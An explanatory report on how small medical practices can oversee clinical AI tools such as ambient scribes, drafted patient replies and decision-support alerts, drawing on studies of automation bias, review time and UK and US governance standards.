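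A physician can notice that a note omits something only if she remembers the visit, and using a scribe may weaken that memory. According to AHRQ, people retain information better when they produce it themselves than when they only read it, so clinicians who use scribes may recall less about their patients than those who write their own notes. This makes the Australian college's advice to check the note soon after the visit more important, because a doctor who leaves her notes until Friday may have forgotten more than she would have without a scribe.

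Fluent wording probably makes mistakes even harder to catch. Older dictation software often produced garbled words that were easy to notice, while an invented sentence from a language model reads as well as the accurate ones around it. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no study that directly tested whether confident language increases automation bias, so for now this is a reasonable suspicion.

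AHRQ also warns that a reliable tool can make its users less vigilant. The experiments can't reproduce this well because their error rates were far higher than anyone would tolerate from a product in daily use. Biro and colleagues put errors in 4 of 18 drafts, and Qazi and colleagues put them in 3 of 6 cases. A physician who has signed 500 accurate notes in a row may catch fewer errors than the participants did. On the other hand, she has a real patient to protect, which could make her more careful than someone in a simulation.

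The FDA's test of independent review depends on explanations of the AI's recommendations, but *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that such explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. One likely reason is that an explanation can be correct but irrelevant to the error, as the reference tool's citations might have been for Dr B. A list of the facts the tool had assumed, such as "no potassium supplements", would have been more useful because she could have checked it with the patient.

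According to the same review, people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify. This is a problem for a small practice, where the hardest outputs to check are often in areas where no colleague has expertise.

### Evidence from hospital specialists

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the study with the largest effects, by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

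These percentages don't transfer to general practice, because family doctors don't grade mammograms and the researchers chose an error rate high enough to study. The effect of experience is more relevant, because a family doctor using software to assess a skin lesion or a retinal photograph is closer to the inexperienced radiologist than to the expert, even if she has practised medicine for 30 years. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that other studies also find non-specialists agree with wrong AI outputs more often. This supports the AMA's demand that the overseer be able to do the task herself, although the results for very experienced radiologists show that ability alone is not enough.

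Electrocardiograms are an older example and closer to everyday practice, because many clinics own a machine that prints an interpretation. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of recordings that the machine wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary drugs to treat the heart rhythm or prevent clots.

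Most of the evidence on whether AI erodes skill also comes from studies of specialists. A 2025 study in Poland followed 19 endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, before and after their clinics introduced AI that highlights suspicious growths. It counted only the 1,443 colonoscopies they performed without AI. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, they found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before the AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of the fall.

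A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The trial measured the share of examinations in which the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

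| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced endoscopists found more polyps while they had AI. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's results after AI differed significantly from its results before AI, so the study showed neither a loss of skill nor lasting learning. This does not refute the Polish result, because the margin of error for the experienced group includes a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. Some of the inexperienced doctors also performed fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase.

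Finding polyps is a visual skill that endoscopists use many times a week, and researchers can count the results of each examination, so it is a poor guide to whether a family doctor who relies on a chatbot becomes worse at thinking of possible diagnoses. The WMA's advice to practise skills that software might replace is a sensible precaution, but little evidence from general practice supports it so far.

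### When clinicians ignore a correct warning

In the experiments with messages and diagnoses, the AI produced an answer and a person checked it. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, reversed these roles. Its AI Consult tool comments after the clinician enters, for example, a diagnosis or a prescription. A green tick means the tool found no problem, a yellow bell marks optional advice, and a red alert stays on the screen until the clinician acknowledges it. She can then change her decision or keep it. Because she decides first, the software cannot anchor her initial judgement.

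*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where a random half of the clinicians had AI Consult, a decision support tool that used an OpenAI model. Independent physicians then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The raters often disagreed about what counted as an error. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

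These gains depended on clinicians acting on the alerts, but at first 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved. The rate was about the same among clinicians who could not see the alerts, so displaying them had made almost no difference. Penda then made the software faster, coached its staff and showed each clinician how she compared with her colleagues. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it.

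Physician raters still found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits where the tool's last verdict on the diagnosis was green. For treatment, the figure was 33.6%. A doctor who relies on a green tick instead of their own judgment is showing another form of automation bias.

A second study at Penda, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026), measured patient outcomes. It randomised 103 clinicians in 16 clinics to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the result favoured the AI group, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Clinicians using the tool recorded more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans, but the trial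 did not show that their patients recovered more often.

A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts from the trial. They rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged 71.6% of these responses unjustified. It rated the advice neutral or worse in only 82 alerts, so at least 634 of the 716 unjustified responses were to advice it considered sound. Clinicians in this sample therefore erred far more often by disregarding good advice than by following bad advice.

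The panel worked from written records and may have missed good reasons for ignoring an alert, such as a patient who could not afford a test. But some alerts clearly mattered. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Penda clinician, Njeri, who listened to an infant's chest after a prompt from the tool and heard a murmur. A specialist confirmed a heart defect, which Njeri said she would have missed on any other day.

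Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who complete a three-year diploma and see patients on their own. Family physicians train longer, so they would probably make fewer of the errors the tool catches and have better reasons for ignoring some alerts. Penda also has a quality team to coach staff and track their responses, which a two-doctor practice lacks. The improvement after coaching therefore seems less relevant to a small practice than the initial finding that clinicians left alerts unresolved as often as colleagues who never saw them.

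### When an override makes care worse

Most guidance treats the physician's power to override the software as a safeguard, which assumes she is more likely to be right when they disagree. For some tasks, this is no longer true. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that starts from a patient's complaint, asks questions and orders tests before giving a diagnosis. On 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83.2% of the time, against 36.1% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. On 325 emergency department cases, it scored 80.3% and the physicians scored 46.8%.

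A practice could get most of this accuracy without Microsoft's system. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 78.9% on the difficult cases with only a short prompt.

An override helps when the software is wrong and the physician is right, and harms when the software is right and the physician is wrong. Suppose a physician who is right in 36% of cases works with software that is right in 83%, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 100 cases, only the software would be right in about 53 (0.83 × 0.64) and only the physician in about 6 (0.17 × 0.36). If she replaced the software's answer with her own at every disagreement, she would lose nearly nine correct diagnoses for each one she gained. If both tend to err on the same cases, as in the Spanish experiment, she would lose even more for each one gained.

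A physician who disagrees with the AI has to judge which of them is more likely to be right, and an earlier trial suggests that this is difficult. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 experiment in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning, and those without it scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

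This is a serious objection to giving the physician the final word in every case. If patients do better when nobody interferes with the software, a strict physician-in-the-loop rule protects the profession's authority at patients' expense. But the Microsoft results support that conclusion only for a particular kind of problem. Every case from the journal had a diagnosis to find, usually a rare one. Hospitals would normally give such patients to specialists or a team, but the comparison included neither. As Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* points out, the emergency cases included only admitted patients, which excluded anyone sent home with harmless chest pain.

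In family practice, most patients with headaches or tiredness do not have a rare disease. A system that excels at finding one might also send many healthy people for scans and biopsies. How often this would happen can't be measured from a set of cases in which everyone is ill. Microsoft's 2025 preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, says that the system still needs validation in everyday settings with ordinary patients. The exchanges were also in writing, and the simulation could generate an answer when a patient's file did not contain one. The study measured whether the diagnosis was correct, but not whether the treatment was safe or the patient recovered. Microsoft plans to test the system with real patients at a hospital in Boston.

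The simulation also removed one of the physician's main advantages by giving her and the software the same file. In a consulting room, she can see that a patient is frightened or remember that he stopped his tablets last year. When she overrides the software because of a fact it lacked, she is usually right, however accurate the software is in general. If Dr B had known about the salt substitute, she would have been right to reject the advice to wait two weeks. But the physician's advantage may shrink as software gets better at asking questions.

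Physicians have much weaker grounds for overriding the software when they have the same information but interpret it differently, particularly if they rarely see the illness. In that situation, it is better to question the patient again, order a test or call a specialist than to choose between the two answers on the spot.

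## How much time does the review take?

Questioning a patient again, calling a specialist and reading a draft note closely enough to notice what it leaves out all take time, and primary care physicians have little to spare. Arndt, Micek and colleagues (2024), in *More Tethered to the EHR*, followed 141 of them at the University of Wisconsin's health system until March 2023. In the final year, for every eight hours of scheduled appointments, the average physician saw 15 patients and received about 65 inbox messages. These included 24 patient calls, 15 portal messages from patients, 14 messages about prescriptions and 12 about test results.

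The physician spent six and a half hours in the electronic record, partly during visits, including 71 minutes on the inbox. Of the total, 84 minutes were outside scheduled hours on clinic days and another 82 were on days without appointments. These doctors averaged only 17 clinic hours a week, and messages kept arriving on their other days, so a full-time family doctor may receive fewer messages per clinic hour.

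The workload does not seem to have eased since. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026), a study of five American academic health systems between 2023 and 2025, found that primary care clinicians without a scribe spent more than eight hours in the record for every eight hours scheduled with patients. Portal messages rose from 0.99 to 2.50 per active patient per year between 2020 and 2025, according to AJMC (2026), a managed care journal. Clinicians must fit any checking of AI output into a workday that already runs past its scheduled hours.

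### What scribes save

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports the first randomised trial of AI scribes, which compared two products with usual practice among 238 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles. Physicians using Nabla spent 9.5% less time writing each note than the comparison group. Those using Microsoft's DAX Copilot spent 1.7% less, a difference that could easily be due to chance. 24x7, a trade magazine, reports that notes took Nabla users four and a half minutes before the trial, so 9.5% is about 25 seconds a note. The physicians used the scribes in only about 30% of visits, so a doctor who used one all day might save more time.

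In a second trial, in Wisconsin, ambient AI reduced burnout and documentation time, according to UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*. But Rotenstein and colleagues, who summarise the trial's results, note that work outside normal hours did not fall significantly when the researchers excluded outliers.

Providence, another American health system, had a much better result. TechTarget's *Providence Health's ACI test shows burnout improvements* reports that its clinicians recovered an average of 2.5 hours a week from after-hours documentation in a randomised trial. The gap may partly reflect how each study measured time. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a 2026 pilot, most physicians thought they were saving hours a week outside clinic, but the record system's logs showed that time spent writing notes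 fell by 13.6 minutes a day.

The largest study, by Rotenstein and colleagues, compared 1,809 clinicians with access to a scribe and 6,772 without. Access was associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation per eight scheduled hours, and 27 fewer in primary care. Time spent in the record outside working hours did not change significantly. The study was not randomised, and at most sites the clinicians chose whether to adopt a scribe, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The researchers suggest that clinicians spent some of the time they saved on other work, such as checking notes for accuracy or answering messages.

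### Does anyone count the reading?

A scribe replaces typing with reading, which computer logs measure much less accurately. Arndt and colleagues warn that the logs of Epic, a widely used American record system, stop counting after five seconds without activity, so they underestimate the time spent on tasks such as reading notes. All five health systems in the large scribe study used Epic. If a physician spends 40 seconds looking at a draft and trying to recall what the patient said, the logs may record only five. They could therefore exaggerate the time a scribe saves, especially for physicians who review drafts carefully.

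Video recordings avoid this problem. Murray, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, filmed nine primary care physicians in Toronto, each seeing four simulated patients, two with an AI scribe and two without. Their main result was a 69% reduction in documentation time, which included typing, handwriting and pasting the note into the record, but not reading it.

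In the same recordings, physicians took 209 seconds to finish the note after the conversation ended when they used a scribe, and 155 seconds when they did not. The 54-second difference includes about 29 seconds of waiting for the software to produce the draft. It just missed statistical significance and is only a rough estimate because the study had nine physicians. With the scribe, physicians no longer spent 194 seconds typing during the visit. The whole encounter, including the note, was about a minute shorter with the scribe, but this could also have been chance.

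A Dutch study is closer to the daily work of a small practice, because it involved real patients and a quarter of its 12 GPs worked in two-doctor practices. In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues (2026) observed 535 consultations instead of relying on logs. Documentation took 43 seconds less per consultation with the scribe. Consultations were again about a minute shorter, though the difference was again not statistically significant. Most of the GPs said they had to review and adjust nearly every summary. Some had previously typed while patients undressed for an examination, and now spent that time waiting.

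These studies suggest that a scribe saves some time but also moves work from the visit to the minutes after it. This could be one reason physicians' evening work has not decreased. If the next patient is already waiting, the physician either reads the draft in a hurry or leaves it until later, when she remembers less of the conversation.

### Drafted replies and alerts

The evidence for drafted replies is weaker. Lozovatsky's remark that physicians often took longer to edit a draft than to write a reply was based on what health organisations had told her, not on a measurement. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) timed 919 replies by 100 physicians at a Dutch university hospital. The median reply took 157 seconds from a blank page, 153 seconds when the physician kept a reasonable part of the draft, and 171 seconds when the physician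 started from the draft but discarded nearly all of it.

Lozovatsky's account fits the bad drafts better than the good ones, though the differences in total time were small. Good drafts saved writing time, but physicians spent about as much extra time reading before they began. Only about a quarter of all replies kept a reasonable part of the draft. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* summarises an earlier study of American primary care physicians, which also found that drafts increased reading time without changing reply time.

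In New York, 75 health professionals used 19.4% of the drafts that their software offered them. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that replies went out about 7% faster with the drafts, or 20 seconds a message according to NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. But the software also drafted replies to messages that nobody answered, which made up 80% of the total, and each of those drafts was another text for someone to look at. A practice could avoid some of this extra reading by turning drafting off for messages that rarely need a reply, if the product allows it.

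Physicians rewrite drafts partly because the software answers a message when they would ask the patient a question. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) compared AI drafts with clinicians' own replies to the same messages. Drafts from small models that a hospital can run on its own computers reduced the expected editing by only about 9% to 20%. The models were particularly poor at asking patients for more information, such as whether they had started using a salt substitute. The study measured differences in text rather than time, and a clinician might accept a draft that differs from what she would have written.

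Newer models will probably write better drafts than the models in these studies did. The hospital in the Dutch study, for example, used GPT-4 in early 2024. But a good draft takes as long to read as a bad one of the same length, so better models reduce editing time more than checking time.

Alerts also take time, and a busy clinician can save most of it by ignoring them, as Penda's clinicians often did. Suppose a prescribing program interrupts a physician 20 times a day. If she considers each alert for 15 seconds, she spends five minutes on them. If she dismisses each one in two seconds, she spends 40 seconds, and on most days no harm results.

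### The example practice

Suppose each physician in the example practice receives 40 sorted test results and 15 drafted messages a day on top of her 20 notes. Suppose also that careful review takes 90 seconds for a note, 15 seconds for a result and 45 seconds for a message. The last column replaces the assumed times for notes and messages with the measurements by Murray and colleagues and Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues.

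| Task | Items a day | Assumed time each | Minutes at half the time | Minutes as assumed | Minutes at double the time | Minutes with measured times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 20 | 90 seconds | 15 | 30 | 60 | 70 |
| Results | 40 | 15 seconds | 5 | 10 | 20 | 10 (still assumed) |
| Messages | 15 | 45 seconds | 6 | 11 | 23 | 38 |
| Total | | | 26 | 51 | 103 | 118 |

Under the original assumptions, each physician spends 51 minutes a day on review, or more than four hours in a five-day week. Most of that time goes to notes, so an error in the 90-second assumption would affect the total more than an error in either of the other two. The estimate of ten minutes for results seems about right. In the Wisconsin study, an average inbox message took a little over a minute, and at that pace 12 messages about results would take 13 minutes.

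The 118 minutes include work other than review. The 209 seconds for a note include typing that the physician would have had to do anyway, and the 153 seconds for a message include reading the patient's question and writing the reply. Without AI, the same 15 replies would take 39 minutes. A physician who reads the whole list of results by the end of the day does the same ten minutes of reading as before the practice bought the sorting program, but in a different order.

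The 27 minutes a day that scribes save in primary care already account for at least part of the time clinicians in that study spent on review. Subtracting the full 51 minutes would count that part twice, so it would be wrong to conclude that the practice loses 24 minutes a day. The calculation should subtract only the extra time clinicians would need to review properly.

Suppose a physician with a scribe sees 20 patients a day and glances at each note for 30 seconds. Spending 90 seconds on each note instead would take another 20 minutes a day. If the scribe saves her 27 minutes a day, she still gains seven. If it saves 43 seconds a consultation, as in the Dutch study, that is 14 minutes a day, and she loses about six overall. If it saves 25 seconds a note, as in the Los Angeles trial, she loses about 12. The scribe may still be worth having, because several studies found that it made the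 work less tiring, but a practice may not get both careful review and a shorter day.

### Review everything, but add no burden

The WMA and the AMA both ask for physician review while opposing extra administrative work. In *Artificial intelligence in health and social care* (2026), the Care Quality Commission, which inspects English practices, expects providers to ensure that AI outputs are "continuously monitored and evaluated". On the same page, it lists the extra workload from human oversight among AI's risks, but it does not say what a practice should do when the monitoring causes that workload.

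The two demands are compatible if a tool saves more time than its review takes. That may be true when a scribe has a record of good drafts and the physician reads fast. It is harder to achieve with drafted messages, which saved almost no time in the Dutch hospital even with the review that physicians gave them. None of the guidance includes advice to stop using a tool if careful review takes as much time as the tool saves, though stopping would be the simplest way to satisfy both demands.

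Few of the documents specify who pays for the time spent on review. The BMA wants the health service to fund time for oversight, and the RACGP tells practices to set it aside. In the United States, much of the work of answering patients' messages is already unpaid. Ten physicians in *Physicians' Experiences Using Secure Messaging for Diabetes Management* said that time spent on messages did not count towards their official workload, and some answered them for hours in the evening. AJMC calls portal messages a "largely uncompensated" layer of care.

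Rotenstein and colleagues estimate that scribes added $167 a month per clinician in visit revenue, or about $8 per working day. That money would have to cover the licence before it paid for any time spent checking notes. The clinicians in the study saw far fewer patients a week than the example physicians do, so a busy practice might earn more. To do so, it would have to fill the time saved with more visits, which would produce more notes to check.

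An owner could instead see fewer patients. Dropping two of her 20 appointments would free about 48 minutes of an eight-hour day, which is nearly enough. But the rest of the work does not shrink in proportion. *Changes In Primary Care Physicians' Electronic Health Record Patterns* (2026) followed 772 American primary care physicians who cut back. Their visits fell by 33% relative to their colleagues' visits, but their time in the electronic health record fell by only 21%.

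Defenders of the guidance can reply that it does not require the same care with every output. AMA policy says oversight should be in proportion to the harm a tool could do. A physician might spend three minutes on the note of a patient who is changing heart medication and 30 seconds on a note about a sore throat. If five of her 20 notes needed the longer check, she would spend 22.5 minutes on notes instead of 30, with most of that time on the notes where a mistake could do the most harm. This is sensible, and experienced doctors already handle letters and results this way.

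Proportionate review can save only limited time, however, because the AMA separately requires a physician's final review of any text that software creates on her behalf, even when the risk is low. In the example, notes and messages take 41 of the 51 minutes. If all the messages go out in the physician's name, she can read some of them faster, but she can't skip any. She can be more selective only with the results, which take the other ten minutes, for example by checking a sample.

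As with the salt substitute, she also can't always tell which outputs are risky before she reads them. The guidance leaves her to decide which ones to treat as risky and how short a check can be before it stops being a review. If she judges badly, she may have to defend her decision after a patient has been harmed.

### Tasks that cost the same for two doctors or two hundred

Review time grows with the number of patients, so a physician in a large group needs about as many minutes a day as one in a small practice. Other parts of oversight take about the same time however many doctors use the tool. Someone has to compare products, read the contract, prepare the training and find out what changed after an update. Robeznieks quotes Lozovatsky as calling many of these steps "lengthy and burdensome" for private practices.

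If these tasks take 40 hours a year, they take 20 hours per physician in the example practice, or about 14 seconds for every note the practice signs. In an organisation with 200 physicians, the same 40 hours come to 12 minutes per physician. A large organisation will probably spend more hours in total because it has more departments to consult, but even 400 hours would be only two hours per physician. The 40 hours are an assumption, but the small practice would still spend more time per physician at any plausible figure.

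Preparing a training session takes the same time however many doctors there are, but each doctor has to attend. When one of a practice's two physicians spends a morning on training, the practice loses half of that morning's appointments.

A practice's size also affects how good its tool is, and so how much correcting the tool needs. Before the Dutch hospital introduced drafted replies, a team of doctors and technicians rewrote the model's instructions three to six times, and six other physicians tested the result for three months. In New York, better instructions raised the use of drafts from 12% to 20%. Seegmiller and colleagues trained models on 144,000 past conversations from a large hospital. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that adapting the software to individual physicians reduced editing by 26%. A practice with two doctors has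 neither the staff nor the data to do this. Unless the vendor or a larger body adapts the tool for it, the practice gets the vendor's standard version and corrects the same kinds of mistakes by hand.

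## Who does the overseeing when one doctor holds several roles?

Oversight schemes usually divide responsibility for choosing and supervising an AI tool among several people. An executive is accountable for the tool, a committee approves it, a safety specialist looks for ways it could harm patients, and a data protection officer reviews how it handles patient information. Clinicians use the tool and check its output, while other staff audit those checks and investigate errors.

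In the example practice, Dr A helped choose the scribe. She uses it all day, checks its notes, would investigate a complaint about them and shares in any money it saves. She may do each of these jobs competently, but some of them are meant to check the others.

### The English safety standard, step by step

England assigns some of these roles in a national standard, DCB0160, which covers organisations that deploy health software. A companion standard, DCB0129, covers manufacturers. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* explains both to general practices. For an AI scribe, a practice would take roughly these steps:

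1. It names a clinical safety officer, who must be a senior clinician with current professional registration and training in clinical risk management.
2. It obtains the risk assessment that the supplier carried out under DCB0129.
3. The officer carries out or oversees a second assessment, of how the tool could cause harm in this particular practice. Staff might hold a workshop and ask what would happen if the scribe left out a medicine or stopped working at midday.
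4. The practice records each hazard in a hazard log, with its possible effect on patients, the controls and the risk that remains.
5. It writes a clinical safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the tool is safe to use.
6. Once the tool is in use, the practice logs safety incidents and reassesses the risks.

In the third step, a practice can add what the supplier doesn't know. The supplier may know that its scribe omits things, but not that Dr A often runs late and signs notes in a hurry. North Central London ICB's *Digital Clinical Safety Report*, a notice from one of the NHS's regional integrated care boards, recommends repeating the review at least once a year, and whenever the product gains features or the practice starts using it differently.

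Alongside the safety case, the practice completes a data protection impact assessment covering what the scribe records, where the data go and who can see them. The practice needs both because a scribe could keep every recording secure and still leave the salt substitute out of the note.

On its page for GPs, NHS England says compliance with DCB0160 is mandatory. But the background paper to its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* says organisations must "have regard to" the standards, a weaker duty to take them into account. A change in the law in July 2025 allows future versions to carry a duty to comply, and they probably will.

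A GP could easily think the standard doesn't apply to general practice. The standard's entry in the official register, NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018), lists hospitals, maternity, mental health, community health and urgent care as its settings but not general practice, although the stated scope covers NHS services in general. The current version also predates AI scribes. In 2025, the review's 11 focus groups identified AI governance as a gap and found the existing ways of enforcing compliance insufficient. They supported keeping the standards mandatory but wanted fewer requirements for less risky products. That would suit a small practice, which could then reserve the full process for tools such as the scribe and the sorting program.

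In the consultation, which closed in September 2026, NHS England asked whether to keep the safety officer, whether to define a supporting role, and whether experienced people who are not registered professionals should be able to do the job, perhaps under supervision. The last change would let the example practice's manager become the officer. She doesn't use the scribe, so she would not be assessing her own work. But she would need a clinician to tell her which omissions matter, and the two doctors whose habits she assessed would also be her employers.

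### Who is responsible for each step?

NHS England's *Software Risk Management in GP Practices* (2025) divides the work of introducing a program into 15 tasks, but calls accountability for them "ambiguous" and advises each integrated care board to settle it locally. In its example, a practice that buys its own software is responsible for most of the tasks, including drafting the safety documents, signing them off, carrying out the controls and finding a suitable contract. If the board buys the software, it takes over much of the paperwork, but the practice must still approve the documents and carry out the controls.

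Even when the practice buys the tool itself, the board remains responsible for the data protection officer's review, so that role is already shared. In the areas of south-east England that the document lists, every board had a provider for data protection but offered only a "limited service" for clinical safety. A practice buying its own tool might have to pay for an outside safety review.

Integrated care boards "are required to complete and regularly review" the DCB0160 documents, according to an NHS strategy quoted in the trade magazine Healthcare Leader. However, NHS England tells practices that boards may help but that practices remain responsible. Both could be right if the strategy covers only software that the boards buy. Either way, a practice that has bought its own scribe would be unwise to assume that the board has completed the documents.

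### What inspectors look for

The Care Quality Commission's guidance for general practices assumes much the same roles. CQC inspectors look for a hazard log and risk assessments for AI tools, and for a responsible safety officer and a digital lead, both with relevant training. They also look for evidence of human oversight, such as audits, a log of significant incidents or other quality improvement work. A doctor who reads every note carefully but never records an error would therefore have little evidence to show them.

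A practice should be able to investigate an error and report it to the software developer and the Yellow Card scheme, which collects reports of problems with medicines and medical devices. It should share the lessons with its staff and safety officer. If patient safety is at risk, it should also tell the board's digital leads or use the national service for reporting safety events.

The guidance does not require the safety officer, the digital lead and the tool's main user to be different people. Dr A could take the training, hold all three roles and report her own errors to herself. If a practice lacks the expertise, CQC suggests asking for help from the commissioning body, a paid third party or a primary care network, which is a group of neighbouring practices that share some staff and funding. Letting one person hold all three roles makes compliance possible for a small practice, but the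 practice could then satisfy an inspector without anyone independent having looked at the tool.

The same page says that using chatbots to support diagnosis and treatment planning "is not recommended". If Dr B's reference tool is a general chatbot, she would find it harder to justify her potassium question to an inspector than her use of the scribe.

### Guidance for chief information officers

NHS England wrote the second version of its scribe guidance for chief information officers and chief clinical information officers, and the appendix for technical and product teams. Its companion document, *AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, is for executives and boards. *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* advises clinicians to check whether their organisation has approved the product and what its rules are, which in the example practice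 would mean Dr A asking herself or Dr B.

Under the guidance, organisations should collect and analyse their monitoring data independently of the manufacturer, for example by recording errors, tracking how staff use the product, and comparing the supplier's performance figures with their own. Independence matters because a supplier has a commercial interest in counting few errors and may not know about those that doctors correct without reporting them. But a small practice signs too few notes to learn much from the comparison, especially during a pilot, which NHS England limits to four months.

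NHS England has also set up a registry of scribe suppliers, which can narrow the choice. But suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete. It does not endorse the products. CQC lets a practice assume that a developer has met the required standards if the tool comes from "an NHS procurement list", but it is unclear whether the registry counts as one, because NHS England says the registry is not a purchasing framework.

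### The American Medical Association's toolkit

American practices don't have to appoint a clinical safety officer. The AMA's main practical help with organising oversight is a voluntary toolkit, *Governance for Augmented Intelligence*, which it developed with the consultancy Manatt Health. Justice (2025), in *To implement health AI, first decide who’s accountable*, lists its eight steps:

1. Make executives accountable and set up a governance structure.
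2. Form a working group to decide on priorities, processes and policies.
3. Assess the organisation's current policies.
4. Write policies for AI.
5. Define how staff propose new tools and how the organisation evaluates vendors.
6. Update the usual process for planning and introducing technology.
7. Set up oversight and monitoring.
8. Prepare the organisation for AI.

Most of these steps make sense for a practice of any size, but they assume more staff than a small practice has. Justice names eight senior posts that often make up the executive leadership, from the chief medical officer to the general counsel. That is twice the number of owners and employees in the example practice. Below these posts are advisory councils, and then representatives of the clinical specialties. AMA's *Governance for AI* (2025), a short summary of the toolkit, calls commitment from the chief executive and other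 senior executives "crucial" and says that an organisation will need an interdisciplinary working group.

The AMA does not seem to have published a small-practice edition of its AI governance toolkit. AMA's *8 steps to position your health system for AI success* says that "physician practices" can follow the steps, but it describes the toolkit as a guide for health care systems. According to Fierce Healthcare's *AMA releases AI governance toolkit for health systems*, the toolkit includes worksheets, sample forms and example policies. A solo doctor could adapt these alone. She could also list the AI tools in her practice and write down which uses she permits, as the summary suggests. The list might be the most valuable part if it revealed AI use she didn't know about, such as a nurse using a chatbot.

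According to the summary, organisations should monitor all AI tools "regardless of their risk level". AMA policy H-480.931 is more lenient because it makes oversight proportionate to the harm a tool could do. A health system has the staff to monitor a program that simplifies exercise leaflets, but a small practice that did so would have less time to monitor its AI scribe.

Physicians can earn continuing education credit by working through the toolkit. *AI Use Among Physicians Has Doubled, AMA Survey Finds* (Texas Medical Association, 2026) reports that 92% of physicians in the AMA's 2026 survey wanted more training. Physicians Practice (2026), a trade publication, concludes from the same survey that staff have adopted AI faster than practices have approved it, trained people or written policies. But training in how to set up a governance committee would not help Dr A notice a missing salt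 substitute. A small practice needs training in how its own tools fail. The supplier is best placed to provide that training but has some reason to play down the failures.

### What separation of duties protects against

Accountants separate duties so that the employee who orders goods cannot also approve the payment. A thief then needs an accomplice, and an honest mistake has to get past two people. In the oversight of clinical AI, theft is a smaller risk than people overlooking their own mistakes or judging a tool too kindly when they chose it or profit from it.

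Suppose Dr A audits her own notes at the end of the month. The note that omits the salt substitute looked complete when she signed it. It will look complete again, and by then she will remember less of the visit. If she finds no errors, she will learn very little about the scribe's accuracy.

The owner also has a financial reason not to look hard for errors. Careful reading can use up most of the time that a scribe saves, so finding many errors would give her a reason to give up that saving. She is liable for those errors, which should make her want to find them. But she saves time every day, while a claim may never come, and in England the state-backed scheme would pay most claims from NHS work. A salaried hospital doctor also likes to finish early, but she doesn't receive the revenue from extra appointments and usually didn't choose the product.

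Separating the roles also has a drawback, because the second person often knows less. Dr B was not in the room when the patient mentioned the salt substitute. Dr B could find the omission only by comparing the note with a transcript, and most AI scribes delete the transcript once the doctor has reviewed it and copied the text into the record, according to Londonwide LMCs, the committees that represent GPs in London. The doctor who saw the patient therefore has to make the first check of each note herself. A second reader is at much less of a disadvantage with the sorting program, because either doctor can read a sample of the low-ranked results and judge whether any of them should have been near the top.

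### Which roles can one person combine?

Applied to the scribe, this suggests the following division of work.

| Task | Usual arrangement in a hospital | Possible arrangement in the example practice | Can the tool's main user do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the tool | Committee and purchasing team | Both doctors | Yes |
| Checking each note | Doctor who saw the patient | Doctor who saw the patient | Yes, because she remembers the visit |
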